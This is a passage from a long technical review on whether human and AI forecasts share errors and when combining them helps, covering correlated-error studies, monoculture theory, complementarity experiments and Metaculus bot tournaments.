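A model that makes different mistakes isn't necessarily useful. In *TimeSeek* (2026), the model whose errors were least like a prediction market's also did badly on the questions where the market was most uncertain.

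A third approach is to use the bias, information and noise model that Satopää and colleagues applied to the Good Judgment Project. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied it to versions of a language model trained with different scoring rules as the reward. The version trained on the Brier score improved mainly by using more information, while noise reduction contributed more to the improvement of the version trained on the log score. Anyone combining forecasts from different models needs to know whether their noise is related, and extending this analysis to pairs of models could show that.

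### The same wrong answer

There is better evidence outside forecasting that models share mistakes, because researchers can test them on multiple-choice questions, which have known answers and several wrong options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and measured how often, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer.

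Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on a set of 14,042 questions with four options each. Picking randomly among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but the most accurate models also did so especially often, even when they came from different companies. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

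This is strong evidence that models don't err independently, but weaker evidence about why. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who had never met would often choose the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and attributed many of these errors to attractive wrong options. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

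Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers are always the same. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a more general one that uses the models' probabilities. It compares how often two models would agree if they picked answers according to their probabilities ($c_{\text{obs}}$) with how often equally accurate but independent models would agree ($c_{\text{exp}}$):

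$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Adjusting for accuracy matters because accurate models often agree just by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A $\kappa$ of zero means the models agree no more often than they would by being accurate alone.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate groups had higher values of $\kappa$. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If the trend also holds for forecasting, the most accurate models may add the least to one another in a crowd forecast.

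But luck can still raise $\kappa$. Suppose two forecasters correctly give every likely event a 90% chance and every unlikely event a 10% chance. Each puts an average probability of 82% on what happens, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.70, while $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.82. This makes $\kappa = 0.39$, although neither forecaster has made an avoidable mistake. Unlike a wrong answer on a test with known answers, a 90% forecast for an event that doesn't happen may not be a real mistake.

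### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Shared mistakes matter more when many people rely on the same system, which is called algorithmic monoculture. The name comes from farming, where a disease can wipe out a region's crop if every field grows the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without a shock like this, and even when the shared algorithm is better than what it replaces.

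In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

In a simplified example, only one of ten applicants is good. A firm's own evaluator ranks that person first 60% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 75% of the time. When either fails, it puts the good applicant in one of the other nine places at random.

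If both firms use their own evaluators, one of them hires the good applicant about 84% of the time, because the second firm often notices someone the first firm missed. If both use the algorithm, this falls to 78%, because when the first firm misses the good applicant, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, which has already ranked the wrong applicant first. Yet each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm's chance of hiring the good applicant is 39% with the algorithm and 38% with its own evaluator. If its rival doesn't, the chances are 53% and 42%.

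Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two hiring firms can both choose to use the same algorithm because it is more accurate than their own evaluators, even though they would hire better people if neither used it. For a wide range of ranking methods, such an algorithm exists no matter how accurate the evaluators are.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to forecasters, because they don't compete for a single correct answer, but they face a similar incentive. A forecaster whose pay or rank depends on individual accuracy has good reason to use the best available AI, even if a greater mix of sources would make the crowd more accurate. The size of the harm also depends heavily on the setting. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the worst possible loss in another model of a hiring market and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there.

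Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. Even when 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Shared mistakes don't explain all of this gap, because 20 perfect evaluators would all choose the same top quarter and leave 75% of applicants without interviews. This measure therefore can't distinguish shared mistakes from correct agreement, a problem that also arises when forecasters predict the same event.

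### Did the Metaculus crowd move toward AI?

Evidence that models are alike doesn't show that people have adopted their mistakes. Spiro looked for this by studying 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro took the crowd's last forecast before November 1, 2022 and its first forecast after February 1, 2023, and calculated three differences:

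- $\Delta$, the change in the crowd's forecast
- $D$, the AI forecast minus the crowd's earlier forecast
- $R$, the eventual outcome minus the crowd's earlier forecast

The crowd did move toward the AI forecast, with a correlation of 0.20 between $\Delta$ and $D$ (p = 0.007). But people and models may both have been moving toward the truth, so Spiro fitted an equation that allows for this:

$$\Delta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 D$$

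The coefficient on the outcome, $\beta_1$, was 0.061 and clearly above zero. The coefficient on the AI forecast, $\beta_2$, was 0.023 and not statistically significant (p = 0.36). At that value, an AI forecast 40 points above the crowd's would be associated with about 1 point of extra movement.

The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. For an 80% chance, it would have needed a coefficient of at least 0.063 or many more questions. Spiro says about 500 questions would be enough, but the reported standard error implies about 1,300.

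The 95% confidence interval for $\beta_2$ is −0.027 to 0.073, which makes a large effect unlikely. If the whole Metaculus crowd had given these AI forecasts a weight of about 14%, as the volunteers in SAGE's 2018 season did with their machine's forecast, the coefficient would have been about 0.14.

However, the later forecasts came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people had had time to make it part of their routine. Spiro also collected the AI forecasts years later from models that didn't exist at the time, so the study tests whether people moved toward the forecasts of GPT-4o and its contemporaries, not toward the answers ChatGPT gave then. If someone copied an early ChatGPT answer that differed from GPT-4o's, that would count as evidence against AI influence.

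The correlation of 0.20 also has a problem similar to the one with the models' errors, because the crowd's earlier forecast is subtracted in both $\Delta$ and $D$. If that forecast is temporarily 10 points too low, the crowd's later correction and the gap to the AI forecast are both 10 points larger. Such errors make $\Delta$ and $D$ correlate even if nobody on Metaculus has ever used AI.

Spiro also tested whether the variance of the crowd's forecasts had fallen, as it might if everyone consulted the same model, and found no change (p = 0.94). But each crowd forecast is the median of many people's forecasts, and the test seems to compare how widely these medians vary from question to question. That is a poor measure of how much people disagree on any one question, because a crowd could go from broad disagreement to everyone copying the same number without changing any median. Detecting that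 would require the individual forecasts.

Even if the effect on individuals is real, it might not change the Metaculus crowd's forecasts. Metaculus forecasters are experienced and were far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. A median also changes little when a minority of people copy an AI. The result therefore can't be extended to crowds of novices, or to Metaculus in 2026.

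### Biases by topic

In a third study, Spiro asked whether people had started to make the same kinds of mistakes as AI. For example, if models expect new technology too soon, people who rely on them might start to do the same. Spiro calculated the average error of the models and of the crowd for five topics, and separated questions that resolved before November 2022 from later ones. Positive numbers mean the forecasts were too high.

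| Topic | Questions before / after | AI error | Crowd's error before | Crowd's error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 points | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd's errors were strongly correlated with the models' errors across the five topics (correlation 0.87, p = 0.053). Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, whereas AI influence would have made the errors more alike. Spiro takes this as a sign that models learned existing human biases from their training data and that forecasters may since have corrected for those biases, especially on technology.

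Five topics are too few to support this. Without the technology topic, which had only 16 early questions, the first correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.55. The later figure for health is based on six questions, so luck alone could easily move the average error by 10 points. In Spiro's own test, the change between the two periods was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.92).

The comparison also seems to have the shared-outcome problem. Spiro used the same AI error for each topic in both periods, and most of the questions used to calculate it apparently resolved before ChatGPT's launch. If unusually many of the early technology questions happened to resolve No, both the models and the early crowd would appear too optimistic about technology. The later crowd forecast different questions, so that chance result would not affect its errors. The correlation between AI and crowd errors could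 therefore be high before ChatGPT and lower afterwards even if neither people nor models had changed.

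## When does combining human and AI forecasts help?

An AI can share many of people's mistakes and still improve their forecasts, as long as it also picks up something they miss. But if the AI's forecast is given the wrong weight, the combination can be less accurate than the better forecaster alone. In the experiments where combining helped, the person and the machine were usually about equally accurate and made different mistakes. The researchers also had plenty of cases with known answers to help them set the weights.

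### What a forecaster has to know about the AI

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) worked out what people need to know about an AI to be sure of gaining from it. Let $\theta$ be the quantity to forecast, $H$ the person's forecast and $A$ the AI's, each minus its average. Assume $H$ is already recalibrated, so it is the best guess of $\theta$ without the AI.

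Much of the AI's forecast may simply repeat the person's. Subtracting the part that $H$ predicts leaves a residual:

$$r = A - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H,A)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}\,H$$

If the AI's forecast is usually 8 when the person's is 10, but this time it is 11, the residual is 3.

Suppose the person knows from experience how the residual relates to the truth. When the residual is positive, they should raise their forecast a little if the truth tends to be higher than $H$, and lower it a little if the truth tends to be lower. Either adjustment reduces the expected squared error, so any new information helps when the AI's quality is known.

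A high AI forecast can be a reason to go lower than the person's forecast, even when the AI does better than chance. If the person and the AI both relied on an article that may be misleading, an unusually high AI forecast suggests that the article pushed the person's forecast up too.

Someone who doesn't know how good the AI is can't tell which way to adjust. In Byun and Wilder's model, this person does know how $A$ and $H$ vary together, because asking an AI for hundreds of forecasts is cheap. They don't know how $A$ varies with the truth, which they could learn only by waiting for outcomes, but they are confident that the covariance is at least $\delta$. Let $\gamma$ be the largest possible shared error covariance, meaning the covariance between $H$ and $A$ among cases where the truth is the same. Some positive weight on the AI then guarantees an improvement if and only if

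$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}$$

The fraction is the human's noise share, the part of the variation in the person's forecasts that doesn't come from the truth. If $\delta$ is 0.4 and the noise share is 0.25, the shared error covariance has to stay below 0.1. This limit is tight, because an error correlation of only about 0.25 reaches it if the truth and the AI's forecasts each have a variance of 1. The limit is higher for a noisier person, and a noise share of 0.75 would raise it to 0.3. The condition always holds when the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

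The guaranteed gain can also be small. In the same example, a shared error covariance of 0.05 guarantees only a 1% reduction in the person's mean squared error, from 0.25 to 0.2475.

In simplified form, the guarantee requires the AI's forecasts to have a larger covariance with the truth than with the person's forecasts. The covariance between the two forecasts comes partly from shared error and partly from both following the truth. At the limit in the example, these parts are 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 0.4, the AI's minimum covariance with the truth. A platform can measure the AI's covariance with people's forecasts right away, but it needs resolved questions to measure the AI's covariance with the truth.

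The standard is hard to meet because the combination has to do better at every level of AI quality the person considers possible. Someone who only wants to do better on average needs just a best guess about which way to adjust, and can accept that the guess will sometimes be wrong. A platform with thousands of questions might reasonably take that risk.

### Tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini

Byun and Wilder then measured how human and AI errors are related in practice. They had GPT-5 answer 181 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects forecasts of real events from people and models. They also had GPT-5-mini forecast the effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments from 2016 to 2022.

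The study tested several prompts meant to make the models' errors differ from people's. Some told the model to predict the human error and correct for it, and others told it to reason differently or withheld background information. The contrarian prompt asked for "an unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. The table shows mean squared errors, which for yes-or-no questions are Brier scores.

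| Task and prompt | Error correlation | Human | Human, recalibrated | AI | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary | 0.963 | 0.514 | 0.154 | 0.451 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.154 | 0.216 | 0.153 |
| Survey experiments, ordinary | 0.216 | 0.0104 | 0.00524 | 0.0285 | 0.00510 |
| Survey experiments, contrarian | −0.338 | 0.0104 | 0.00524 | 0.0351 | 0.00490 |

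On ForecastBench, the contrarian prompt roughly halved the error correlation but barely changed the combined forecast. On the survey experiments, it made the correlation negative, the only time this happened among 12 pairings of prompt and task, and the gain over the recalibrated human forecasts rose from 2.7% to 6.5%. The prompt also made GPT-5-mini less accurate on its own, even though combining it with the human forecasts helped more. With only 43 experiments, though, the small difference between these gains could easily be luck. Recalibrating the human forecasts halved their error, a far bigger improvement than either version of the AI provided.

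The ForecastBench results have a serious problem. The human experts' forecasts had an error of 0.514, while answering 50% every time would give an error of 0.25. Even picking each outcome by coin toss and calling it certain would give an error of only about 0.5. The experts therefore gave, on average, less than a 50% chance to what actually happened. GPT-5's error was almost as high, and it fell greatly when the prompt told the model to be unreasonable.

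Byun and Wilder describe the data in an appendix but don't explain the score of 0.514. Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, wouldn't explain it either, because halving the score to convert it still leaves it slightly worse than always saying 50%. Some outcomes in the data set may be reversed or matched to the wrong forecasts. That would make the experts and GPT-5 look wrong together, give better scores to forecasts that disagreed with them, and let recalibration remove much of the error. All three happened here, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm the cause.

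Until someone explains the human score, the correlation of 0.963 is poor evidence that people and GPT-5 make the same mistakes. Chance in the outcomes also inflates any correlation between raw errors. The recalibrated score of 0.154 is hard to interpret too, because if 19% of the events happened, anyone could get that score by forecasting 19% every time. The theorem doesn't depend on any of these data, and the survey experiments are a better test of it.

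### When adding people made the AI worse

A tournament on business ventures gives a clearer case of a combination that failed. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) chose 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Nineteen models each read anonymized summaries of every pair of projects and predicted which would raise more, and these predictions gave a full ranking for each model. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects.

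Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is the average for random guessing. The best investor scored 0.45, the worst scored 0.04, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Giving the best investor and Gemini equal weight scored 0.67, worse than Gemini alone. Adding GPT-5 Mini to Gemini instead scored 0.77, but that improvement was not statistically significant.

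Replacing the equal weights with better ones would hardly have helped, because the investor was less accurate than Gemini and added little that Gemini's ranking didn't already contain. The published scores imply a correlation of about 0.58 between the two rankings. At that correlation, the best possible weighting gives the investor only about 4% of the weight and leaves the score at 0.74. If the correlation had been 0.2, a plain average of Gemini and an equally skilled investor would have scored about 0.77.

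Comparing every combination with Gemini is a hard test, because Csaszar and colleagues could identify the best model only after the projects closed. The average model scored 0.51. But Gemini and versions of GPT-5 were again among the best in a second sample of 26 projects, so someone choosing in advance could probably have found a good model, though perhaps not the best one. The tournament collected rankings instead of probabilities, so it can't show whether a combination would have been calibrated.

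Combinations also tend to fall short when people see the AI's answer and then decide for themselves. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting input from an AI. The effects below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean the person with AI did better than the benchmark.

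| Results included | Benchmark | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| All | Person alone | +0.64 |
| All | Person or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 |
| Person better than AI | Person alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | AI alone | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but when the AI alone outperformed people alone, people would have done even better by always accepting its answer. In those cases, people with AI did 0.74 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Roughly speaking, they closed a little over half of the gap between people alone and the AI.

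Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite an experiment that used the same procedure for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

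Combining human and AI forecasts statistically could still help despite these results, because a formula can give a strong AI 95% of the weight, which a person who has just formed an opinion may find hard to do. The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical one had 30 trials and never told participants the right answers.

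In experiments where the AI explained its answers, the effect of combining person and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was +0.30 if participants also learned the right answers and −0.31 if they didn't. No experiment assigned this feedback at random, and the positive figure is based on only 24 results and has an interval that includes zero. Forecasters often learn the outcomes only months later, and Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from delayed or noisy feedback.

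### When mixed pairs did better

Some of the strongest evidence for combining people and machines comes from image recognition. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, distorted 1,200 photographs to four different degrees. They asked 145 people to sort the photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs sorted the same photographs and gave a probability for every category.

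The researchers fitted a statistical model to pictures with known answers, then used it to combine pairs of judgments on other pictures. A person paired with a program was usually more accurate than two people or two programs. Unlike the meta-analysis, this study compared people and programs as sources of a second opinion.

The mixed pairs, each made up of a person and a program, did well because their mistakes were less alike. The underlying correlation between mistakes was about 0.4 for a mixed pair, compared with about 0.7 for two people or two programs. The formula for the effective number of independent forecasters gives about 1.4 for a mixed pair and about 1.2 for two people or two programs.

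Even so, mixed pairs won only when the person and the program were fairly close in accuracy. When Steyvers and colleagues recalculated this range assuming completely uncorrelated errors, it was wider but still limited.

Confidence ratings helped too. On the most distorted pictures, a rule that used only the categories the human and the AI chose was right 63.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.8% when the rule also used their confidence ratings and corrected for their typical mistakes.

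Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) found similar benefits in neuroscience, this time with language models, in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. The task in each of 100 test cases was to tell a study's real abstract from a version with altered results. The three models, all versions of Llama 2, were slightly more accurate than the human experts.

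The researchers combined the answers with logistic regression. Let $x_H$ be the person's confidence, positive if they chose the first abstract and negative if they chose the second, and let $x_A$ be the same for a model. The probability $\hat p$ that the first abstract is real is then

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = b_0 + b_H x_H + b_A x_A$$

The weights $b_H$ and $b_A$ come from cases with known answers. For probability forecasts, the natural choice for $x_H$ and $x_A$ is the log-odds. The formula then combines and recalibrates the forecasts in one step.

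Adding a person improved every team of one, two or three models, and pairing a model with a person worked better than pairing it with another model. Adding a person no longer reliably helped when Yáñez and colleagues ignored how confident the people and models were. On the distorted photographs, though, leaving out confidence did not change their method's results for mixed teams.

The researchers deliberately didn't use the models that did best on this task, and they chose test cases where people came closer to the models' accuracy, because a much stronger model might have left nothing for people to add. The study is therefore good evidence that people slightly less accurate than a model can help it, but it doesn't show that people can still help the best models of 2026. Picking out a real abstract is also easier to score than forecasting, because the answer is available immediately.

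### How much weaker can a partner be?

Both the failures and the successes follow from the size of the errors and how closely they are related. Suppose the better forecaster's departures from the best available forecast have standard deviation $s$, the weaker one's have standard deviation $w$, and the two correlate at $\rho$. If neither forecaster is biased, a simple average beats the better forecaster alone only if

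$$\frac{s^2 + w^2 + 2\rho s w}{4} < s^2$$

The best weighting gives the weaker forecaster positive weight as long as $\rho$ is less than $s/w$. The table shows how many times larger the weaker forecaster's noise variance can be than the stronger's before including the weaker forecaster stops helping.

| Error correlation | Simple average | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | No limit |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
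| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

For example, suppose a person's noise variance is 2.5 times an AI's and their errors correlate at 0.4. A simple average has 19% more noise variance than the AI alone. Giving the person 16% of the weight instead makes the variance 6% lower than the AI's, but a weight above about 33% makes it higher.

In the picture and neuroscience experiments, the partners were close in accuracy and the researchers fitted the weights to cases with known answers. The venture tournament averaged a strong model with a much weaker person who ranked the ventures similarly. In most of the experiments in the meta-analysis, people chose the weights themselves. GPT-5-mini's contrarian forecasts had the kind of errors that help when forecasts are combined, but they were much less accurate than the recalibrated human forecasts, so they could improve the combination only a little.

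Fitted weights work only if the relationship between the person and the AI stays the same, which is much more likely when classifying photographs than when forecasting world events. Byun and Wilder tested this by fitting weights to survey experiments on all topics but one, then applying them to the omitted topic. For experiments on immigration attitudes, the error was about six times as large as with weights fitted to that topic. It was about 50% larger for experiments on the credibility of sexual misconduct claims, but slightly smaller for those on gender norms. The fitted rule also weighted the human forecasts, so a change in people's accuracy could also have caused the larger errors.

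## Metaculus tournaments: which teams of bots work

Since 2024, Metaculus has run tournaments in which bots (automated forecasters, usually a language model with search and written instructions) forecast future events. Ten Pros, forecasters whom Metaculus hires for their track records, answer some of the same questions. In both 2026 tournaments, the combined forecast of the ten best bots was about as accurate as the Pros'. Adding many more bots made the combined forecast worse. The results are much less informative about calibration, because the main score mixes calibration with everything else that makes a forecast good or bad.

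### How the tournaments work

In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. One question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Just over half the questions had yes-or-no answers, and the rest required a number or a choice between several options. The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half.

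Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots so that no bot could copy them. The Pros could see and discuss each other's forecasts, though, which makes them more like one of the Good Judgment Project's teams than like ten independent people. They also had AI tools to speed up their research, although those Metaculus asked in 2025 said learning to work as a team had helped more. Some bots looked up prediction markets and similar Metaculus questions. So the tournament compares a team of people who could use AI with bots, some of which drew on human forecasts.

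Metaculus chooses the bot team by ranking the bots on the questions that the Pros didn't answer and taking the top ten. Luck on those questions doesn't carry over to the questions that both bots and Pros answered. Each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts on yes-or-no questions and the average of their probability distributions on numeric questions.

### From −20 to almost zero

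Metaculus compares the teams with a head-to-head score, which is a difference between two log scores:

$$\text{head-to-head score} = 100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bot team's probability for what happened}}{\text{Pro team's probability for what happened}}$$

Zero means both teams gave the outcome the same probability, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Suppose the bots forecast 60% and the Pros forecast 75%. If the event happens, the bots score −22. If it doesn't, they score +47, because they gave that outcome a 40% chance and the Pros gave it 25%.

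| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (implied by the p-value) |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 66% instead of 80%. A score of −1.25 means they typically gave it about 1% less.

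The first four scores aren't fully comparable. Metaculus explains that the "team" in the fourth quarter of 2024 was a single bot. The 2024 tournaments also had only yes-or-no questions, and Wilson and Bash of Metaculus report that numeric and multiple-choice questions were added in early 2025. Bots scored worse on the new types. In the second quarter of 2025, they scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, −23.2 on numeric ones and −32.9 on multiple-choice ones. The apparent decline from 2024 to 2025 may therefore have little to do with the bots getting worse.

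The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 was nearly 19 points, or about four standard errors, which is much too large to be luck. Some of it could come from an easier set of questions, since the questions were different, but the bots gained on all three question types and were slightly ahead of the Pros on numeric questions (+3.47).

The change from spring to summer, however, was well within chance (p = 0.784). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the difference between the bots and the Pros. With an average difference so close to zero, that implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could really have been 6 points better. The spring result is more precise than the summer one.

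In the spring tournament, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger.

### Better individuals, equal teams

Individual Pros were still ahead of individual bots in 2026. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot on the shared questions. Wilson reports that in summer, Pros took six of the top ten places, including the top four.

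The spring leaderboard shows that combining forecasts helped the bots more than it helped the Pros. The Pros' individual Peer scores averaged 22.6, while the six members of the bot team that made the top 20 averaged 18.0. The difference between two Peer scores is roughly a head-to-head score, so the typical Pro was nearly 5 points better than even these six bots. When each team's forecasts were combined, the two teams were only 1.25 points apart.

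Taking the median probably helped the Pros less because they had already shared much of what they knew, and each could adjust to the others before the question closed. The bots couldn't see each other's forecasts, so they kept more of their differences until Metaculus combined them. Independent-first elicitation tries to preserve the same advantage in people.

Metaculus doesn't report whether combining the Pros and the bots would have done better still, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. If the head-to-head score on a question is $h$, averaging the two teams' probabilities scores at most $h^2/800$ points above the midpoint of the two teams' scores. The spring confidence interval implies that $h$ had a standard deviation of about 18, which makes this gain about 0.4 points. The midpoint was about 0.6 points below the Pros' score, so the averaged forecast would have been roughly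 level with the Pros alone.

In the second quarter of 2025, the teams' forecasts were much further apart, so the bonus could have been nearly 3 points. But the bots were so much less accurate than the Pros that averaging would still have made the Pros' forecast worse. The wider interval in summer 2026 suggests that the teams disagreed more than in spring, which would increase the potential gain from averaging. These estimates apply only to a plain average, and a fitted rule might do better.

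### Ten bots or 274

Metaculus tested larger teams by adding lower-ranked bots. In summer 2026, the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, and all 274 bots together scored −12.08. Teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten.

The spring results followed the same pattern. The best bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2. The four-bot team scored highest, but the differences between these small teams were too noisy to pick a best size. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around 50 bots.

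Metaculus adds bots in order of rank, so larger teams are also less skilled on average, and this test can't show whether size itself makes a team worse. If all 274 bots had been as good as the top ten, a team of 274 would probably have done at least as well as a team of ten.

It wouldn't have done much better, though. Averaging $n$ equally accurate forecasters gives $1 - 1/n$ of the noise reduction that an infinitely large crowd would give. That is half with two forecasters, three-quarters with four and 90% with ten, whatever the correlation between their errors. The spring results fit this quite well, since the score improved with the second bot and then hardly changed. The lower skill of the third to tenth bots could easily have cancelled any small gains from adding them.

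Adding weak forecasters doesn't necessarily make a crowd less accurate, so the fall beyond ten bots is more informative. Suppose ten good bots each have a noise variance of 1 and 264 weaker bots each have a variance of 2. The table gives the variance of a simple average.

| Correlation between any two bots' errors | Ten good bots | All 274 bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 1.37 |

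If the bots' errors were independent, the full crowd would easily beat the top ten despite its weaker members. When errors are strongly correlated, the extra bots cancel few of them and mainly make the combined forecast less accurate. The real teams used medians and the real bots were less uniform, but a drop of 12 points is hard to explain unless the weaker bots shared errors. These could be mistakes about particular events or a general tendency to be too cautious.

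The bots are likely to make the same errors. More than 60 of the spring bots belonged to Metaculus and used the same prompt of about 30 lines. Most of these differed only in their language model, and eleven used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements. The median of all the bots counts each Metaculus bot as a separate forecast.

The top bots used similar models too. The ten best-placed outside developers who answered Metaculus' spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Their bots could still differ in how they searched for news and turned it into a forecast. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, which covers 39 developers from fall 2025, those design choices matter much more when everyone uses a leading model.

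Running several forecasters inside one bot doesn't guarantee that they're independent either. One developer built a set of supposedly separate forecasters and found that they had all misread a question's resolution criteria in the same way.

A fairer test of team size would draw teams at random from one pool. Metaculus could, for example, take the 20 bots that did best on the qualifying questions, form many random teams of three and many of twelve, and compare them on the shared questions. The average skill of the members would then be the same at both sizes. Metaculus could also count all the bots that use the same model as a single vote and see whether the large team then does better.

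### Choosing five forecasts

Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, fixed the number of forecasts at five per question and tested whether it was better to take all five from the best model or from a mixture of models.

Aitchison and colleagues used five models and 113 yes-or-no questions from the tournament in the second quarter of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 were general-purpose models. The fifth was a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Mantic had trained on other forecasting questions. Each model answered every question three times, so a team could include up to three forecasts from the same model. They scored all 101 possible teams.

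The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. To measure how much each member mattered, they compared this team with the best team that left the member out:

$$\Delta_m = S(\text{best team}) - S(\text{best team without model } m)$$

Here $S$ is the team's average Baseline score, Metaculus' rescaled log score.

| Model | Forecasts in the best team | Points lost without it |
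|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | about 1.7 |
| Trained gpt-oss-120b | 2 | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | less than 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, yet it was the hardest to replace. GPT-5 and Gemini were nearly interchangeable because their forecasts were so similar. Mixing just those two gained at most about 0.6 points over the better one, while moving weight to the specially trained model gained about 2.7. The five models' individual scores were within a few points of each other, so including a less similar model could help without sacrificing much accuracy.

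This explanation is sensible, but the ranking is less certain than it may seem. Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions to choose the best of the 101 teams and to score it. A team chosen this way usually owes part of its score to luck. Even if all five models were equally good and equally similar to one another, one team would still score highest, and its members would look harder to replace than the models left out.

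Luck could explain much of the 1.7 points. Suppose that swapping Grok for another model typically moves the team's forecast from 80% to 83% or 77%, and that 80% is the right probability. The score on a question would then change by about 5 points if the event happens and about 22 if it doesn't. Over 113 questions, the standard error of the average change would be about 1 point. Searching through 101 teams leaves even more room for luck.

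Aitchison and colleagues didn't calculate confidence intervals. They treat the ranking of the models as robust and the exact sizes as indicative, but without intervals the ranking is uncertain too. They could check it by choosing the best team on half of the questions, scoring it on the other half, and repeating this over many random splits. Metaculus' qualifying round already separates the questions used for selection from those used for scoring.

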